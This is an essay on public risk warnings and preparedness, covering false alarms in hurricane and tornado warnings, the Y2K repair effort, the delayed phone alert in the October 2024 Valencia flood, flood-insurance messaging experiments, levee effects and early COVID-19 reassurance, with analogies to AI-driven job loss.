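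In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents outside shops in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42 per cent had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, and that 76 per cent had made the same choice both times. Only a few of those who said they would stay for the next hurricane blamed earlier false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81 per cent of them had stayed for both storms.

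Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise does not prove that Bertha's false alarm did no harm. But it is evidence against the idea that one unnecessary evacuation makes people less willing to evacuate the next time. Confidence in officials may be more easily damaged than willingness to evacuate. Only 6 to 8 per cent of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the Weather Channel. Dow interpreted this as a loss of official credibility, but the team had no interviews from before the storms for comparison.

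Failing to warn of a tornado can also damage trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service. People with less trust had weaker intentions to respond to a future tornado warning. Forecasters who warn less often to protect their credibility may therefore lose it when a tornado strikes without a warning.

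### Why actual and perceived ratios give different answers

The Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning has proved false, or why, so people estimate the share of false warnings from what they happen to notice. Lim and colleagues' respondents gave estimates that were unrelated to the official figures for their counties. Their estimates averaged 39 per cent, while the official figures averaged about 87 per cent.

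People also define false alarms differently. Officially, a warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. A resident whose fence blew down in the same storm may still think the warning was a good one. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, and about 7 per cent described a test or a faulty siren.

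People may respond differently to false alarms and near misses. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds nobody else there. This is one town's story, but an alarm with no danger behind it probably does more harm than a near miss. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be transparent, which can reduce scepticism. An explanation would at least let residents tell a near miss from a broken siren.

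A person's estimate of false alarms also depends on their habits and attitudes. Someone who follows every alert will notice more false alarms and is probably readier to take shelter, which could explain why Lim and colleagues' more sceptical respondents acted more. Someone who distrusts forecasters may also give a high estimate but not take shelter. The official ratio avoids this problem, but it describes a place rather than a person, and places differ in their housing, their storms and how well people can see a tornado coming. Neither measure isolates the effect of a false alarm on the person who experiences it.

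### What happens when the warning includes a probability

An experiment can isolate that effect, because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In the salting game, students followed the aid's advice less when 68 per cent of its warnings were false than when 60 or 64 per cent were. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers call this the first controlled evidence they know of for a cry wolf effect in weather decisions, and a moderate one. Lowering the share of false warnings from 64 to 60 per cent made no reliable difference. Students also followed the advice less at 53 per cent, which was sensible because its advice was then not to salt the roads when the chance of freezing was well above 20 per cent.

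Students who saw the probability of freezing beside the advice made better decisions and followed the advice more closely than students who saw only the advice. They also trusted the forecasts slightly more (2.7 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6), but the gap was just 0.1 where false alarms were most frequent. Stating a probability therefore did more to help people use a fallible warning than to preserve their trust. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar cost-loss game, also found that probabilities persuaded more people to take protective action than unqualified recommendations did, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect.

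A probability can still reassure people too much. In an earlier experiment with the salting task, students who saw a chance of freezing between 17 and 23 per cent salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was worth its cost. A vague caution is not a substitute for a number either. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* reports that 1,660 Canadian severe thunderstorm warnings in 2022 included a reminder that such storms can produce tornadoes, many more warnings than there were tornadoes. The reminder is always true, so it can never be a false alarm, but it gives people little reason to take shelter.

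The game's players were students with only a few dollars at stake, so families deciding whether to leave home may respond differently. The game also covered only ratios between 53 and 68 per cent. However, the effect may persist when the stakes are real. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a paid forecasting game and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

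### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, warned managers about this in the trade newspaper *Computerworld* in 1993. By the late 1990s, governments and consultants were warning that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail on 1 January 2000.

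The year 2000 warnings gave a fixed date and concerned a fault that engineers could find and knew how to repair. Programmers could expand each year to four digits, or have the program treat low numbers such as 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. They could then test the repair by setting the clock forward. In protection motivation theory's terms, response efficacy (the belief that a response will work) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out) were both high. An accounts clerk who hears that AI will take her job has no fixed date to prepare for and no way to test her preparations in advance.

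Managers also had legal reasons to act. US regulators required listed companies to disclose how ready they were. In 1998 Congress protected firms from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, so that they could share what they had learned. A 1999 law gave firms up to 90 days to fix a fault before a customer could sue. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion in total on the year 2000 problem.

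Very little then went wrong. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome. People soon began to ask whether the danger had ever justified the money spent.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on the year 2000 problem had been unnecessary. Italy and Russia had done comparatively little and had no more trouble than countries that spent heavily. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs and also avoided serious trouble. Many organisations had begun using dates in 2000 months before the new year, for budgets and forward orders, without the wave of failures the forecasts implied. Quiggin thought incentives explained the excess, since a manager who did nothing risked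 blame for a disaster, while nobody would be punished for being too careful.

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, has defended the effort by pointing to serious faults that engineers found and repaired beforehand. The comparison with Italy is also imperfect, because countries and firms that spent little often depended less on old, custom-built software. Small businesses mostly ran standard packages, which the manufacturers had corrected for all their customers, so even businesses that did nothing benefited. Those who started late could use tools and experience that earlier spenders had paid for.

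Quiggin's evidence is therefore strongest against the last part of the spending, which went on systems whose failure would have been only a nuisance. An office could have waited for a spreadsheet to break and fixed it that afternoon. We can learn much less from the evidence about the central systems of large banks, because almost no bank left them unrepaired. Waiting for a payments system to break would also have been a considerable gamble. By the cost-loss standard, repairing in advance can be justified for some systems and not for others.

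The dispute over the year 2000 problem has lasted because the repairs removed the evidence that would have settled it. An evacuation doesn't stop a hurricane, so residents can return to flooded homes and see that the warning was right. But a repaired computer keeps working, so anyone checking the warning afterwards would count it as a false alarm unless they could find a similar system that nobody had repaired. The same could happen with jobs. If a firm retrains its clerks before it automates their work, there may be no layoffs, and the executive who predicted them will seem to have been wrong.

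## The Valencia flood of October 2024: an institution that warned too late

Officials who wait for more certainty before warning people avoid false alarms, but the harm may come before the warning. On 29 October 2024, a storm over the Valencia region of eastern Spain flooded dozens of towns and killed 229 people there. The national weather agency issued a red alert, its highest, at 7:36 that morning. The regional government did not send an alert to residents' phones until 20:11, when many homes were already under water.

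Spaniards call such a storm a dana, from the Spanish initials for an isolated low-pressure system high in the atmosphere. Much of the evidence about the day comes from a criminal investigation by Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns. Nobody has stood trial yet, so her rulings are provisional. The two former officials she is investigating have contested them.

### Who knew the hazard and who could order an alert

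AEMET, the weather agency, forecasts the rain, and the Júcar river authority measures the flow in the rivers and ravines around Valencia. Both belong to the central government, but regional governments run most emergencies. The central government also manages ES-Alert, which makes every phone in a chosen area sound and display a message. Maldita.es' *Beware of this message* (2024) explains that the regional government had to decide whether to use it that day. The central government could have declared a national emergency and taken command, and the region could have asked it to, but neither did.

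AEMET did warn the public directly. Two days before the flood, it put the chance of torrential rain at 70 per cent, according to ABC News' *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*. According to a timeline published by the environment ministry, MITECO (2024), AEMET urged people at 9:20 on the day of the flood to keep away from riverbeds, ravines and low ground. The ministry oversees both agencies, so its timeline gives one side's account.

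But VilaWeb's *People trapped in a deadly trap* (2024) reports that it had barely rained around Valencia city. The water came down the Poyo ravine from the hills inland. Residents who looked outside had little reason to act on a rain warning, so they depended on someone watching the ravine to warn them of the flood.

### The midday statement

At 8:15 that morning Carlos Mazón, then president of the regional government, messaged his ministers. According to Diari Valencia's *Judge in DANA case adds WhatsApp messages and calls from Camarero*, he wanted them to "flood" the media with data, which would make the government look alert and "calm people down".

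Later in the morning he told reporters that the storm was moving towards the Serranía de Cuenca, an inland mountain range, and that in the rest of the region, "by around six in the evening, the intensity is expected to decrease" (VilaWeb's translation). He also said that the reservoirs were well below capacity and urged caution. VilaWeb puts these remarks at about 11:30, while ABC News puts the prediction at 13:00. Both may be right, because he also posted the prediction on social media in the early afternoon and later deleted the post, according to Valencia Life's *Hundreds feared dead in Valencia flooding*.

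Mazón's prediction that the storm would ease went further than AEMET's forecast. AEMET had set its red warnings to run until 18:00, but forecasters can extend a warning, and they extended these at 17:54. In a call at 11:54, a forecaster told regional officials to expect the heaviest rain in the northern interior that afternoon, and said it might drift further inland during the night. *Aemet Admits Cuenca Reference in 29-O Calls as Government Backs Its Forecasts*, a Particle.news digest, reports that AEMET acknowledges mentioning Cuenca in its calls but denies suggesting that the storm would ease in Valencia. Mazón, or whoever briefed him, may have assumed that the danger would be over when the warnings were due to expire.

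His good news about the reservoirs soon became irrelevant. At 11:38 the river authority emailed regional officials a reading of 350 cubic metres per second on the river Magro, and minutes later the region's emergency centre alerted towns along it. By 14:00, according to the NZ Herald, water had almost reached the windows of low houses in Utiel, on the upper Magro.

Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, messaged Mazón at 14:11 that things were getting complicated in Utiel. TodoAlicante (2025) reports that she got no reply. He then had lunch with a journalist for about four hours and joined the emergency committee at around 20:30.

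### Three hours in the emergency committee

The committee began meeting at about 17:15, with national officials joining by video link. Its members worried most about the Forata dam on the Magro. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, proposed a phone alert for the Utiel area as soon as the meeting began, according to Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*. Shortly before 18:00 the head of the river authority asked for an alert to the Magro towns, and at 18:05 the authority declared that the dam might fail. At 18:35 a central government official told the head of the region's emergency call centre that the alert was necessary. A minute later the committee decided to send one, but it took another 95 minutes to go out.

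Ruiz Tobarra found that the alert system was fully operational and that a technician validated the message in 2 minutes and 35 seconds, as Diari Valencia's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* reports. She thinks the committee could have sent an alert at 17:20.

While the committee discussed the dam, the Poyo ravine overflowed. The river authority had measured 264 cubic metres per second there at 11:40, and the region had warned people to stay away from ravines. Readings then fell steadily to 29 at 15:50. The authority emailed no further flow reading until 18:43, when it reported 1,686, more than six times the morning figure. The falling readings had much the same effect as a reassuring message, although nobody intended them as one, and officials could easily take the silence that followed to mean that the flow was still low.

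The authority's automatic system also emailed the emergency centre about heavy rain over the ravine at 16:57, 17:02 and 17:57, and the emergency line received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00. The centre had less than half its planned staff that day. According to Ara Balears' *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025), technicians did not tell their superiors about the ravine, partly because they "were not authorized to interrupt" the committee.

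The committee learned of the Poyo flood only after 19:00, from pictures and mayors' phone calls. It then had to widen the alert area and agree on a text. Pradas doubted whether she could legally confine people to their homes, and officials consulted the government's lawyers. Mazón's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, sent her messages in the last minutes before the alert, according to the transcript of a hearing in the lower house of parliament (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). At 19:54 he asked her not to confine anyone and added "Calma". At 20:08 he wrote that confinement required a state of alarm, which only the central government could declare. At the hearing, a member from the Basque party EH Bildu told him that the region's flood plan already listed confinement as an ordinary measure.

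The officials seem to have treated the alert and confinement as a single decision. Confining a province is very disruptive, so under the cost-loss rule only a fairly high chance of disaster justifies it. A small chance is enough to justify asking people near rivers to spend the evening upstairs, because this disrupts their lives very little. The committee could have sent that advice at once and continued to argue about confinement.

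At 20:11, the government sent a message advising people to avoid travel. It advised them to stay at home and move to a higher floor only in a second message at 20:57, although both pieces of advice appear in Pradas's handwritten notes on the draft. The judge called the first alert late and wrong in content, because many victims died in their homes and garages as well as on the street (La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025)). In fear-appeal research terms, the government had raised people's sense of threat without telling them the action most likely to help.

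Accounts differ on how many of the victims had died by then. The judge says most had, but Majorca Daily Bulletin's *A year on from the Valencia disaster* puts the share at one-third. *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana* (Pitarch, 2026) reports that Mazón's lawyers counted 41 deaths after 20:00 and denied that he had caused them. If that count is complete, more than 80 per cent of the victims died before 20:00. The total has also risen, to 231 in some reports from 2026, and the judge has added people who died later of the consequences.

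### The regional government's defence

According to Crónica Económica, Mazón has argued that 29 October was "two different days", with an ordinary storm until 19:00 and a catastrophe afterwards. He said AEMET had spoken of at most 180 litres of rain per square metre. The EH Bildu member who questioned Cuenca in Congress objected that 180 was a threshold the rain could exceed. The rain reached 772 litres per square metre in 24 hours at the wettest point, according to the Real Academia de Ciencias, Spain's academy of sciences.

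His argument about the ravine is stronger. Cuenca told Congress that officials from every administration and party had testified that nobody at the meeting had information about the Poyo ravine. The head of the emergency call centre partly supported him. She testified that she did not hear the head of the river authority, who was attending remotely, mention the ravine, and that she would have expected a special warning. If this testimony is right, national officials share some responsibility for what the committee did not know.

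Ruiz Tobarra does not accept that ignorance excuses the delay. She pointed out that people were calling for help from 17:10, and concluded that the regional government knew how serious the situation was (Ara's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government knew perfectly well*). Its telephone operators knew, but that does not establish that Pradas did. Ignorance is a weaker defence for the delay in warning the towns on the Magro, because officials had known of the danger there since midday and Suárez had proposed an alert for them at the start of the meeting.

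### Whether the reassurance delayed the alert

After a calm public statement, residents may stop watching for danger, and officials may hesitate to raise an alarm because it would mean contradicting their leader or admitting that the government was wrong. Politicians who played down COVID-19 in early 2020 faced a similar difficulty when they changed course.

The evidence that this happened in Valencia is circumstantial. Mazón had said things would improve at 18:00, and around that time his officials were debating whether to send a warning that would frighten hundreds of thousands of people. He was not in the room to withdraw his prediction, and VilaWeb records no further public comment from him about the floods until after 21:30. His instruction that morning to project calm is also consistent with his chief of staff's messages that evening. AEMET's head of climatology in the region testified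 that the call for calm surprised him, according to Ara's *Aemet's head of climatology*.

But in the published testimony, no official says they held back because of the midday statement, and nobody has measured how many residents heard it or relaxed because of it. The missing ravine readings, the preoccupation with the dam and the legal doubts could explain most of the delay even without the statement. Mazón could have reduced the risk by making his reassurance conditional, for example by saying the rain might ease by six but that people near rivers should go upstairs if AEMET extended its warning. Officials could then have raised the alarm without contradicting him.

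### Bodies that acted on the same forecast

Other institutions acted on less information. The University of Valencia suspended classes the day before the flood. On the day of the flood, Mazón called that decision "excessive" at a meeting with unions and employers. About 20 town councils and dozens of schools also closed, Today in the Markets reports, and by early afternoon the provincial council, which Mazón's own party ran, was closing its workplaces.

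The university only had to know that travelling to class might be dangerous, not which ravine would flood. It could decide for its own staff and students without asking anyone else, and it could make up a lost day of teaching. Its decision would have been reasonable even if the storm had passed harmlessly and made it look like a false alarm.

The government of neighbouring Castilla-La Mancha activated its weather emergency plan at 23:00 on 28 October, 72 minutes after AEMET sent it new warnings and an hour before the first orange warning took effect. A single directorate could activate the plan based on a forecast. Activating a plan takes few resources because it mostly puts officials on standby, but it does not guarantee safety, since seven people died in the region.

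Valencia's government had a decision-maker. A technician testified that Pradas had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. But the government appears to have lacked a rule for when to send a phone alert. Pradas's lawyers argue that no protocol existed and that the committee debated at 19:00 whether an alert might cause a stampede (Particle.news' *Pradas appeals ruling to keep Valencia flood case open*). If officials had settled such questions in a quieter month, they would not have had to do so during the flood. An employer that retrains its own staff is in roughly the university's position, while a labour ministry that needs lawyers, other departments and a leader's approval before it can act on a forecast of job losses is closer to the committee's.

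Earlier governments had also passed up chances to prepare. In the mid-2000s the engineer Federico Bonet worked on flood defences for the Poyo, but the plans were abandoned after the 2008 financial crisis. He said in *Spain's Hurricane Katrina Moment Saw Officials Ignoring Warnings* (Orihuela, Hernanz Lizarraga and Gualtieri, 2024) that spending €200 million on such works seems ridiculous during the long stretches without a disaster. Campaigns to prepare households years ahead have to overcome the same impression. Mazón's government had also closed an emergency coordination unit soon after taking office.

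### Resignation and investigation

In March 2025 Ruiz Tobarra named Pradas and Pradas's deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso, as suspects in an investigation of negligent homicide and injury. Mazón resigned that November. In his speech (*Lea el discurso completo*), he admitted that he had been wrong to keep to his schedule on the day of the flood, but repeated that the midday data had shown that the ravine was dry and that the storm would leave for Cuenca at six.

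Only a higher court can investigate Mazón, because he is a member of the regional parliament, and that court refused to do so on 16 March 2026 (El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026)). By October he had nevertheless joined the case as a kind of "potential suspect" (Marco's *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (2026)). The judge has extended her investigation to April 2027, and concluded in October that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths by doing their jobs (El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026)).

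Future officials may warn earlier, perhaps too early, if they expect to be prosecuted for failing to warn. Managers similarly overspent on the year 2000 problem when they could be blamed only for inaction. So far the judge has limited who faces prosecution. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* that in November 2026 she declined to open speculative investigations of the mayors of flooded towns, who in her view had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency.

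## Preparing households for floods: norms, efficacy and the trust placed in levees

When the alert finally reached phones in Valencia, residents could do little except go upstairs. Homeowners who prepare years ahead can insure the house, fit barriers to the doors or find a safer place for their documents. But they have to put money or effort now into preparing for a flood that may not come for decades, and they can always delay until next year. A clerk wondering whether to retrain because of AI is in a similar position, so preparing a home for floods is a closer comparison than evacuation.

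JungKyu Rhys Lim, a communication researcher, tested whether explaining why flood insurance is worth having and how to get it would encourage people to buy it. Lim found that these explanations did not help, although protection motivation theory implies that they can.

### Explanations and social norms

The Natural Hazards Center's *Risk Communication to Motivate Flood and Hurricane Risk Mitigation* describes four online experiments that Lim ran with 5,027 residents of flood- and hurricane-prone US states. Two were about flood insurance and two were about water barriers for the home. Participants saw mock Facebook posts styled like a government campaign, with randomly assigned messages, and rated how strongly they intended to act.

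Two of the experiments tested efficacy information. The posts explained why people should take the measure, how to do it, or how little time or money it needed, or told readers they were capable of it. None of these messages raised people's intentions to take the measure, and Lim reports that the messages lowered them. This is evidence against the theory that warnings would work better if they included efficacy information.

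The other two experiments tested social norms, meaning what other people do or think one should do. Lim, Liu and Atwell Seate, in *Are you prepared for the next storm?*, tested four messages on 2,286 participants. For each message, the table shows how much higher intentions were, on a scale from 1 to 7, among people who saw only that message than among people who saw none.

| Message | Example | Insurance | Water barriers |
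|---|---|---|---|
| What others do | Over 10 million Floridians have bought flood insurance | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| What forecasters think | All your local forecasters agree that people in hurricane-prone areas should buy it | +0.75 | +0.40 |
| What neighbours think | Most of your neighbours think you should buy it | +0.43 | +0.32 |
| Harm to others | Your damaged home can harm other homes and lower local property values | +0.61 | +0.30 |

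Only the two largest effects, 0.75 and 0.61, were clearly more than chance. For water barriers, three of the messages strengthened participants' belief that other people expected them to act, and participants who believed this had stronger intentions to act. But the messages' overall effect on intentions was too uncertain to show that they worked.

Even the insurance figures are probably too high. Each experiment had 16 groups, so every estimate for insurance relies on the same comparison group of about 70 people who saw no message. If those people happened to be unusually reluctant, all four messages would seem more effective than they were. Averaged over the other messages, intentions were 4.66 without the forecaster and harm messages, 4.83 with the forecaster message alone and 4.88 with the harm message alone. With both, they were only 4.72, perhaps because people don't expect a forecaster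 to talk about property values.

The first message may have failed because Florida has more than 21 million residents, so a reader could work out that about half of them had not bought insurance. Campaigners often face this difficulty because few households prepare for disasters, and people who see an accurate figure may conclude that doing nothing is normal.

### Why the explanations may have failed

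The efficacy messages may have been weak. In the slides for Lim (2021), in *Risk Communication to Motivate Disaster Risk Mitigation*, the text under a heading about the cost of flood insurance told readers that all providers charge the same rates and that a quote is free, but not what they would pay. Another message called buying insurance "easy as A-B-C". People are more likely to doubt that they can afford the premium every year than that they can phone an insurance agent, and the posts did not address affordability.

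The price of insurance and the time it takes to buy may therefore explain part of the result. A message cannot lower the premium, and a list of steps can remind people that buying a policy also takes time, which might explain why intentions fell. But the norm messages did not reduce the price or the time either, and two of them still raised intentions to buy insurance.

Readers may already have known some of what the posts explained, since people on the Gulf Coast hardly need to hear that hurricanes can affect their community. But the posts also included facts they may not have known, such as that most home insurance excludes flood damage and that a new flood policy takes 30 days to start. Familiar facts would also be more likely to leave intentions unchanged than to lower them.

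The best explanation seems to be that the messages were weak. If so, the experiments are stronger evidence against fact sheets than against efficacy. Lim also put much the same facts into a story about Sam, who lived in the reader's state and had bought insurance before a hurricane. The story helped in some cases with insurance but not with barriers, so presentation probably matters too.

The norm messages may also have worked partly by raising perceived threat and efficacy. If every local forecaster thinks you should buy insurance, you have reason to believe that floods are likely and that insurance is useful. The message about harming other homes is also a fear appeal, in which the victims include neighbours.

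Efficacy looked more promising in Lim's earlier surveys of 3,468 people. *Developing effective communication for climate change adaptation and disaster risk mitigation* reports that self-efficacy and social norms were both strongly associated with preparing. But people who have already bought insurance know from experience that they can do it, so confidence may be a result of preparing as well as a cause.

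### Officials and flood victims in Mozambique

Part of Quelimane, a Mozambican port of about 350,000 people, floods every year. Households that reported the damage from a single flood estimated it at 39 per cent of a year's income on average. *Preparing for Urban Floods in Mozambique* (Leeffers, 2022) tested two six-minute videos there in the months before the 2021–2022 wet season. Both used the same images to describe the risk of flooding, its effects and how to prepare. In one, two local officials delivered the information, and in the other, two residents drew on their own experience of a flood. A third group watched a video about the city's history and economy.

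Leeffers randomly assigned whole city blocks to the videos. Interviewers surveyed 642 residents and 300 block chiefs, the community leaders who pass on warnings, and then showed the videos on 3,536 further visits. The officials' video raised awareness of flood risk by 0.26 standard deviations and the intention to prepare by 0.45. The victims' video had a smaller effect on awareness, which could be due to chance, and almost none on overall intentions (0.03).

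Since the content was the same, the difference must come from the speakers. People in Quelimane trust community leaders and disaster officials more than their neighbours, which probably helped. The victims' video made viewers more likely to think others would approve of preparing, and more willing to share information with neighbours. Yet their intentions barely changed, so a stronger social norm is not always enough. Both videos also combined the threat with practical advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the advice contributed.

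The officials' video increased people's intentions to make an emergency plan, store valuables safely and improve their homes. It had no clear effect on their intentions to identify a shelter or help clean the drainage canals. Leeffers points out that those actions depend on the authorities and on other residents. Similarly, a worker may be able to start an evening course alone but still depend on employers for the job it is supposed to lead to.

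Evidence on behaviour was mixed. The day after the interview, residents and chiefs received a text message offering information about the cyclone warning system if they replied "yes". About 42 per cent of the comparison group replied "yes", and neither flood video raised the rate. Among ordinary residents, the officials' video may have lowered it by 8 percentage points, perhaps because viewers felt they had heard enough. A later message invited suggestions for the local government. The officials' video raised the response rate by 7.5 percentage points from 17 per cent, mostly because more chiefs responded. Neither measure shows whether anyone repaired a roof or made a plan before the rains.

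Some field experiments have measured such actions. In one that Leeffers cites, Allaire gave flood-prone households in Bangkok practical information about their neighbours' insurance purchases, and more of them bought insurance. This suggests that local, useful information about what others do can persuade people.

Leeffers also had residents play an insurance game for money. In each of six rounds, they could pay 100 meticais, about $1.60, to protect 200 from a one-in-six chance of loss. About 60 per cent of people who had lost in an earlier round bought the insurance, between 12 and 21 percentage points more than people who had not. Leeffers interprets this as evidence that experience makes people prepare. But under the cost-loss rule, the insurance was worth buying only if the chance of loss exceeded 100 / 200, or 50 per cent. At a one-in-six chance, it cost three times the average loss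 it prevented. An earlier loss may therefore lead people to over-prepare.

### Emails, postcards and letters

Making a message more personal can also attract attention. In December 2023 a large Australian bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in bushfire-prone parts of New South Wales, advising them to clear their gutters, maintain their lawns and remove flammable items. Half the customers, chosen at random, received a version that named their suburb in the subject line and heading. In this group, 0.96 per cent clicked for more information, compared with 0.48 per cent of the others (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*).

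That is twice the rate, but only 62 people clicked instead of 31, or about one extra click for every 200 emails. The change cost almost nothing, so a bank might reasonably adopt it. But the researchers did not measure what people did to their homes, and whether someone clicked doesn't show whether they cleared their gutters. The body of every email also named the suburb, so the experiment tested only the effect of putting it where people would see it first.

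Frightening people is a less reliable way to get their attention. In the American experiments reported in *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* (2022), homeowners who saw images of destruction online felt worse than those who saw ordinary landscapes, but had the same intentions. Such images sent on postcards reduced information-seeking as the risk to the recipient's own property rose. This looks like a defensive response among the people who most needed the information.

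In October 2011, Zurich's authorities wrote to everyone who owned a building in the city's flood hazard zones. The letters described possible damage and ways to prevent it, and linked to a map. Maidl and Buchecker (2015), in *Raising risk preparedness by flood risk communication*, sent a survey to 1,500 owners, and 34 per cent replied. Awareness and preparedness were low on average, but they found that the campaign had a statistically significant effect on preparedness.

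This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The city wrote to all the owners, and those who had never taken an interest in floods were less likely to read the material, so readers may have been better prepared even without it. Owners also had to look up the online map to learn which hazard area they were in, which the least interested were unlikely to do. The city's last severe flood had been a century earlier, so owners had little experience to prompt them.

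### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it. Residents who see the levee and stay dry year after year may feel safe, prepare less and build more behind it, which researchers call the "levee effect". A flood that breaks through or overtops the levee can then cause more harm than floods did before the levee was built. After engineers built levees at Char Jabbar in Bangladesh in 1964, many people moved in behind them. A cyclone in 1970 sent water over the top and killed about 6,000 people.

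The Jamuna River, also in Bangladesh, allows one of the more direct comparisons because a levee has protected only its right bank since the 1960s. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, compared a rural area on each bank and two towns with stronger and weaker protection. Population density grew faster in the better-protected places. The record flood of 2017 covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land, but about 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and 1 in the unprotected one. The rates were 2 in the better-protected town and 1 in the less protected one.

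The death figures are weak evidence. Those rates imply roughly nine deaths across all four places, given the populations in the paper, so a single capsized boat could have changed the result. The researchers urge caution because the differences were small and the places also differed in literacy and other respects. They attribute the deaths partly to complacency, but they compared death rates and settlement patterns and did not measure whether people behind the levee felt safer or prepared less.

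The evidence on population is stronger, though it leaves the cause uncertain. The two towns grew at similar rates before the levee, and Sirajganj then grew much faster than Gaibandha, as the levee effect would predict. But the gap seems to have opened after the original levee was built, and that levee served both towns. Engineers strengthened the Sirajganj section only in the 1990s. Governments also have more reason to protect a town that is already growing. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, a study of American floodplains, likewise reports that the effect of levees on urban growth is hard to separate from the many other causes.

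Moving behind a levee can also be a good decision. On the Jamuna, protected areas suffered less damage from ordinary floods and had more economic growth and higher farm incomes. Computer models described by UC Davis estimate that the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million in damage a year. But up to a third of the homes behind it had a higher risk of damage than they would have had without it, because a failure would be catastrophic.

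Suppose a river floods an unprotected house one year in ten and does 10,000 in damage each time, an average loss of 1,000 a year. A levee reduces the chance of a flood to one year in 200, but when the levee fails, the water arrives suddenly, runs deep and does 150,000 in damage. The average loss is now 750 a year. Full insurance at 500 a year would be worth buying both before and after the levee is built, although the owner will probably see far less reason to buy it afterwards.

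If a levee has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, an official who says it will hold for the coming year has a 99.5 per cent chance of being right. Over a 30-year mortgage, however, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 per cent. The official can therefore be right about an ordinary year without giving residents a reason to drop their flood insurance, and decades without a flood are little evidence of how bad a rare one would be. An economist who points out that accountants survived spreadsheets and payroll software is relying on the same sort of record, which is good evidence about changes of that size but weaker evidence about a much larger one.

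People can also rely on other kinds of protection. *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, a systematic review, reports that support from family and neighbours can make households less likely to store supplies or learn emergency skills, possibly because they expect help and so see less risk.

Official flood maps can have a similar effect where there is no levee. In ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, the researcher Sanchez explains that American maps divide land into an at-risk side and a "minimal risk" side, although the danger continues past the line. Owners on the "minimal risk" side do not have to buy flood insurance or meet strict building requirements, so living there is cheaper, and development clusters just outside the mapped floodplain. Buyers there may go without insurance because nobody requires it,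 whether or not they feel safe.

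## COVID-19: early reassurance, later fear, and an experiment on fatalism

An epidemic can prove a reassuring forecast wrong within weeks, because infections may double every few days, whereas people behind a levee may wait decades to learn whether they were right to rely on it. A 2026 essay likened the arrival of AI to February 2020, when most people still expected the new coronavirus not to affect them. Researchers have provided some evidence relevant to this comparison by linking what Americans heard on television that winter to what they did and to how many people died.

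### What officials said in early 2020

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Through much of February, politicians of all persuasions and experts such as Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, still suggested that the virus would probably be contained (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022, *Opinions as Facts*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was gloomier. On 13 February its director predicted widespread transmission, and later that month a senior CDC official said it was a question of when, not if.

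President Trump told Fox News on 2 February that the United States had "pretty much" shut the virus out. On 9 March he accused the media and the Democrats of inflaming the situation and quoted the surgeon general's view that the risk to the average American was low. He declared a national emergency four days later and soon advised people to avoid groups of more than ten.

Trump had been more worried in private. In a recorded February interview, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. In another recording, on 19 March, he said he had wanted to play the virus down, and still liked doing so, because he did not want to create a panic. Carlos Mazón gave his ministers a similar reason on the morning of the Valencia flood.

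Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist who ran a large survey project on the pandemic, said in an Aarhus University press release that his data gave authorities no reason to fear panic. He said they should explain the challenges and the right response as clearly as possible. But his surveys began on 19 March, when the public already knew about the danger, so they are weaker evidence about how people react to a first warning.

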